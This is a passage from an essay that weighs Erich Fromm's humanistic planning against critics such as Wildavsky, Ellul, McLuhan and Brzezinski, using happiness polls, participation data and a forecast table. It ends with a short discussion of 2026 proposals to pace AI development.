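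Newman also raised the problem that modern knowledge is so hard to understand that people feel they have no idea what is going on. Fromm answered that even most physicists cannot follow the latest work in a neighboring branch, and that nobody needs to know the latest discovery to have a say about his own life. On foreign policy, he was convinced that a reader of a good newspaper knows about as much as the leading members of the State Department, and perhaps more, since the reader is not exposed to some of their misinformation.

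Fromm's claim about foreign policy is exaggerated, since officials also have information that newspapers lack. But his general point holds for many questions about ends. A citizen can judge whether nurses should have more time for patients without knowing how to program the computer. Such choices are harder when they depend on technical facts, such as how many more people would die on the waiting list.

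### Vague ends and limited power

Words such as "growth" and "joy" may also be too vague to guide a plan. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield (1959) wrote that people may state an end so loosely that they have to reduce it to "operational" terms before it can guide them. The planners of the invented hospital did this when they turned "a nurse who knows them" into minutes at the bedside and stable schedules. Planners can make Fromm's ends specific in this way, but they have to do it case by case, and they can get it wrong. For example, a nurse could spend the extra minutes with a patient without ever talking to him.

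The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (Wildavsky 1973). He defined planning as the ability to control the future through present actions, and he judged it by results. He argued that trying to plan is not itself planning, just as wanting to be wise is not wisdom. If every attempt counted, nearly everything people do on purpose would be planning, and the word would no longer distinguish it from other deliberate action.

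Wildavsky thought national planning had failed everywhere, from poor countries to France and Japan. He argued that planners need to know what a government's actions will cause, both within each area of policy and across areas that affect one another. In a long-range plan, each mistake distorts the next step. Planners also need enough power to change what other people do despite opposition. A normative theory of planning would therefore have to include a political theory of what the government ought to do.

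Fromm had a theory of ends but little of the knowledge that Wildavsky demanded. He did not know which reforms would make people less bored, and Wildavsky thought that theories of society involving human motivation were "barely alive". This is a serious objection to humanistic planning for a whole country, and equally to a government that tries to manage society by extrapolating trends. It matters less for a single factory or hospital, where people can try a change, see what happens and reverse it. Fromm came closest to this approach when he told Newman that society could "experiment" with face-to-face groups.

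Reviewers also doubted that Fromm had the power his plan required. Gusewelle found the book engrossing as a warning but thought the plan for local groups and a national forum had "an awful ring of lameness and inadequacy". He asked how many failed causes had already tried the same strategy. Kirkus Reviews criticized Fromm for assuming "too readily" that something less than a violent upheaval would be enough. Kisker feared that the proposals would remain pious wishes, a pun on Fromm's name, which means "pious" in German.

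Kisker also accused Fromm of assuming that people are originally good. This is unfair, because the 1959 paper rejects a "naive belief in man's goodness". The complaint about power is harder to answer. When Newman said that only something enormous could break the grip of a megamachine, Fromm replied, "Well I have hope. Or I do hope."

Fromm's consumer revolt would give people power without their having to win an election, since companies cannot survive if customers stop buying. But a boycott works only if many people join it, and by Fromm's own account most people were passive consumers.

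## Where Fromm and his critics part, and what the evidence shows

Gusewelle and Kisker doubted that small groups and boycotts could redirect a country. Other critics disagreed with Fromm more deeply. Some thought no society can choose how its technology develops, and Marxists thought a society can do so only by changing who owns the technology.

### Can a society change the direction of its technology?

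Fromm believed that the direction could change, because he traced it to values, which people can give up. He did not expect them to do so all at once. *Historical Transformation and Prophetic Vision* (Yoshiy, 2026) connects this patience with Fromm's reading of the Hebrew Bible. In that reading, human history begins when Adam and Eve disobey God, the first free act, which separates people from nature. They cannot return to the garden, so they have to create a new harmony by developing their own powers. Fromm took the prophets' "messianic age" to be this new harmony, which people bring about step by step, without waiting for God and without the complete break with the present that Marcuse thought necessary.

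Yoshiy finds a condition for liberation in Fromm's account of the Exodus. The Israelites turn against their oppressors only after years of suffering, and they blame Moses when his first demands make their lives harder. Fromm concluded that people must be able to suffer from their situation before they can free themselves, and that the first steps toward freedom frighten them. This complicates his account of consumers. If the entertainment industry keeps them from becoming aware of their boredom, it also removes the suffering that might make them want something else.

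McLuhan, in *Noble purpose, but to what end?*, thought electric media had made Fromm's question obsolete. In his view, people in the nineteenth century had secure identities and goals because machines gave them new power. Radio and television then surrounded everyone with information from everywhere at once, which he said made fixed positions and fixed targets impossible. He therefore dismissed the adjustment of ends to means as a "fragmentary 19th-century problem". He cited jazz and the miniskirt as signs that the new media were turning people back into a tribe.

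Jazz and miniskirts are weak evidence about whether a government can set a goal and build the means to reach it. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and American astronauts landed there eight months after the review appeared. That goal was fixed, though Fromm would not have chosen it. McLuhan also wrote that since Sputnik only "ecological programming" could keep humanity going, but such a program needs an aim too, even if it is only survival. His objection would be harder to answer if he claimed only that media change what people want, so a planner who asks them about their needs may get a different answer a few years later.

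In *The Technological System*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1980) started from Fromm's own rule: "Anything that can be done must be done." Whereas Fromm treated this as a value that people hold, Ellul thought it described how technical work proceeds whatever anyone believes. In his account, technicians begin with the tools, materials and methods that earlier work has left them. Each specialist then aims for something just beyond what is currently possible. Once it becomes possible, people look for a use for it, so the solution often comes before the problem. People add purposes such as human happiness last, to justify the work, and narrow them to what technicians can deliver. In this way, he argued, the nineteenth century reduced the ideal of happiness to material well-being.

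If this is right, talking about ends changes nothing. Ellul mocked Charles Reich, an American law professor who expected a new consciousness to bring technology under control. In Ellul's summary of Reich's view, values and ways of life change, "and poof! Technology has no more power." This criticism applies less easily to Fromm, who also wanted a guaranteed income, new political bodies and different taxes. But his plan required people to change their values before they would create any of these, so he too depended on the step that Ellul thought ineffective.

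Ellul admitted that the Americans had given up their supersonic airliner, but called such refusals very rare. Congress ended the airliner's funding in 1971, after opponents had campaigned against its cost and noise. It did so even though Britain and France were developing a rival, Concorde, which they went on to build.

Ellul's other example was Sweden, where Thorbjörn Fälldin took office in 1976 after promising that no nuclear plant would be running by 1985. Ellul saw the promise weakening almost at once, and argued that people can rarely cancel a project once competent technicians have completed it. He was right about Sweden, which had twelve reactors by 1985. But in November 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting the finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran.

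These refusals are enough to disprove a law without exceptions, though Ellul could say that they are rare. Each also concerned a single device, while Fromm wanted to redirect technology as a whole. In a note, Ellul calls voluntary limits the only genuine control of technology and says that setting them creates freedom. He and Fromm disagreed mainly about how likely people were to set them. Ellul also feared a shared final goal, because a goal that seemed obvious to everybody would close the system completely. This is a good reason for planners to keep arguing about ends even after they have agreed on some.

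Orthodox Marxists thought Fromm had mistaken an effect for a cause. In their view, companies and governments build weapons and automatic factories because these serve the owners of capital, so new values will change little while ownership stays the same. Ellul rejects this conclusion but supplies some evidence for it. He notes that capitalists sometimes hold back an invention that would make their existing equipment worthless. In such cases, people do not do something that is technically possible because it does not pay.

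But changing ownership did not produce a different technology either. Publicly owned Soviet industry built the same kinds of nuclear weapons as American companies did, and it polluted on a huge scale. Fromm had allowed for this in *The Revolution of Hope*, where he wrote that public ownership "might be a necessary, but does not constitute a sufficient condition" for a humane society (quoted in Fuchs, 2019, *Erich Fromm and the Critical Theory of Communication*). He was thus less sure in the book that society could do without public ownership than some of his milder proposals suggest.

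An essay in The New York Review of Books discusses the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta, a Marxist who expected automation to lead to a much better socialist society. The reviewer points out that the capitalist countries had developed the most advanced technology without changing their social system, while Czechoslovakia had socialism without that technology. The hopes behind Richta's work came from the political reforms of the 1960s, and the invasion of August 1968 ended them. The reviewer concludes that people who treat technology as an abstract force overlook which groups control it and for what purpose.

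The historian James Gilbert made a similar complaint about the United States when he reviewed *Between Two Ages* in *Partisan Review*. He thought American politics was failing because so little in it was still political, whereas Brzezinski had blamed passion and emotion. Gilbert argued that society had left most decisions about technology to corporations, institutes and universities, and that this had made technology a tool of profit and manipulation. Fromm wanted his face-to-face groups to take back some of these decisions.

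Fuchs thinks policy is still guided by the rule Fromm described, that people ought to do whatever is possible. He cites a 2018 British government paper that compares artificial intelligence to Gutenberg's press and promises that it will bring prosperity. The paper shows optimism, which the rule does not require, since people can build a weapon because they are able to, without expecting any good from it. A test of the rule needs a case in which people can build something but fear the result.

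Such a case began in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend the rules to their own advantage. The Associated Press had reported in September that chatbot subscribers were suing four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown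 was an illegal agreement among competitors. Ellul wrote that changing technology from within would take people who are both technicians and determined critics of it, a combination he found "hitherto inconceivable". The letter's signatories come close to it. But asking for a slower pace is easier than keeping to one while rivals go on, and these are still proposals.

### Were people becoming passive and unhappy?

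Fromm based his diagnosis of American life mostly on his lecture audiences and the letters he received. These were a poor sample, because people who go to hear a critic of modern society or write to him are probably more dissatisfied than other Americans.

Michael Maccoby, an American psychoanalyst who had worked with Fromm in Mexico, gathered evidence more systematically, using questionnaires. Fromm called such questionnaires "interpretative" because the researcher considers the attitude behind an answer as well as what it states. In *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973), he reported that about 10 to 15 percent of the people in Maccoby's samples were predominantly death-loving. This attitude correlated with support for greater military power and for repressing dissenters.

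Maccoby's method can pick up attitudes people do not admit to, which suits a theory of unconscious boredom. But a researcher who already accepts the theory may read it into the answers. The questionnaires also measured attraction to life or death, not boredom. Even if the two are related, 10 to 15 percent is far below the half of the population that Fromm thought dimly sensed that something was wrong. And a survey taken at one time cannot show that people were getting worse.

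Polls that simply asked people how happy they were go back further. The economist Richard Easterlin collected Gallup's American results in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). The share who called themselves very happy rose from 39 percent in 1946 to 53 percent in 1957, then fell to 43 percent in 1970. The General Social Survey, which began in 1972, found for more than four decades that about a third of Americans were very happy and only about one in eight "not too happy". Reported happiness fell sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic.

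This evidence supports Fromm's claim that having more does not make people happier, since Americans became much richer over the same decades. But it does not support his picture of a largely miserable population unless one accepts his idea of unconscious boredom, which no poll could refute.

The psychologists Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi partly avoided this problem in *Television and the Quality of Life* (1990). They gave people pagers and asked them to record what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager beeped. People watching television felt relaxed and passive. The relaxation tended to end when they switched the set off, but the passivity lasted longer. This finding resembles what Fromm wrote about goods that relieve boredom without curing it, and it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the unconscious.

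Evidence also suggests that people became less active in public life. In *Bowling Alone* (1995), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that the share of Americans who had attended a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year fell from 22 percent in 1973 to 13 percent in 1993. Fromm wanted to revive this kind of meeting. The figures fit his worry about passivity better than the happiness polls fit his worry about misery, though they do not show that consumption caused the decline.

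Some critics think Fromm underrated people. Żyłka (2015) argues in *Od technokracji do (utopijnego) humanizmu* ("From Technocracy to (Utopian) Humanism") that people can defend themselves against manipulation, or at least judge their situation and choose their own way. Boycotts and protest movements show that many do. But people who can judge for themselves may not do so, and Putnam's figures suggest that fewer were doing so in public.

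The internet has since made the word "passive" harder to apply. Fuchs describes consumers who help produce what they consume, for example by writing posts and supplying the personal data that social media companies use to sell advertising. Someone who posts all day is active in the ordinary sense, but Fromm would ask whether posting develops the person's own powers, which cannot be judged from how much they post.

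### Who forecast better?

Kahn and Wiener made a projection and stated its assumptions, while Brzezinski described a society he thought was certain to come. Fromm mostly warned of what would happen if people did not change course. Such a warning is not proved wrong if people heed it and the disaster does not happen. But he also estimated how likely the disasters were, and those estimates are forecasts.

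| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | American output per head of about $10,000 in 2000, in 1965 dollars | Roughly $8,000, because growth averaged between 2 and 2.5 percent a year |
| Brzezinski | The Soviet Union falls behind and changes gradually | It fell behind, then broke up in 1991 after only a few years of reform |
| Brzezinski | Eventually leisure is the rule and active work a privilege of the most talented | In 2000 about two thirds of American adults had or wanted a job, the highest share on record |
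| Fromm | America perhaps probably becomes a megamachine, and nuclear war is very likely | No nuclear war by the end of 2026, and no society that works as a single machine |

Kahn and Wiener's main figure of $10,000 was about a quarter too high. They had assumed that the growth of an unusually good period would continue, but it slowed in the 1970s. The result still falls within the range they gave for growth of 2 to 4 percent, so the range was a better guide than the single figure.

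The Soviet forecast comes from *Between Two Ages*. Gilbert (1971), a hostile reviewer, found that part of the book interesting and reports that Brzezinski expected change to come as the old leaders died off and a new technical class tried to free its work from ideology. Three elderly leaders died between 1982 and 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev then began his reforms. But Brzezinski had also argued that pragmatism was making nationalism and ideology unnecessary. In 1979, while he was Carter's national security adviser, religious revolutionaries took power in Iran, and the Soviet Union later broke up along national lines.

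He was more accurate about surveillance. Phones, cameras and databases now make it possible to follow a person almost continuously, as he expected, though private companies hold much of the information. Ellul thought Brzezinski had identified the features of the new society very accurately and objected only to the word "technetronic", which seemed pointless to him because electronics is already part of technology.

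Gilbert was less impressed, complaining in Partisan Review that futurology "scarcely leaves the present" or exaggerates it into a caricature, and that Brzezinski never showed how the new age would grow out of the existing one. The record supports this criticism fairly well. Brzezinski did best with developments already visible in 1970, such as the spread of computers and the sluggishness of Soviet industry. He went wrong where he assumed that work and politics would simply follow the technology.

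Fromm's gloomiest forecasts are hard to judge. The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the risk was small, nor does it refute Kahn's estimate of an even chance of one by 2000. The forecast of a megamachine is easier to judge. By the late 1970s Ellul was arguing that one could quite easily prove that society had not become a machine, because it was full of breakdowns, chaos and areas that technology had hardly touched. He added that personal relations still mattered in even the most bureaucratic organizations. This remains true of the United States.

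Fromm's claim about alternatives has also held up poorly. In a sentence that McLuhan quotes from the book, Fromm wrote that "we are at the crossroads", with one road leading to a mechanized society or nuclear destruction and the other to a renaissance of humanism. Americans did not take the second road, at least not by creating his groups and national council, but they have not reached the end of the first either. Fromm set no date, so a defender can say that they are still heading there, but he did not allow for a society that gets by for half a century with some of the faults he described and without most of the remedies.

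Fromm was more successful in predicting that computers would take over thinking, a change he called the second industrial revolution. For a long time this looked exaggerated. In 2015 Żyłka counted it among the book's ideas that science had made outdated, because brain research had shown that the human mind was far more complex than people assumed in the 1960s. AI systems now write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so Fromm's prediction now looks more accurate than her correction. He had said only that the change was beginning. Brzezinski was more specific and thought that machines able to surpass people might arrive in the twenty-first century.
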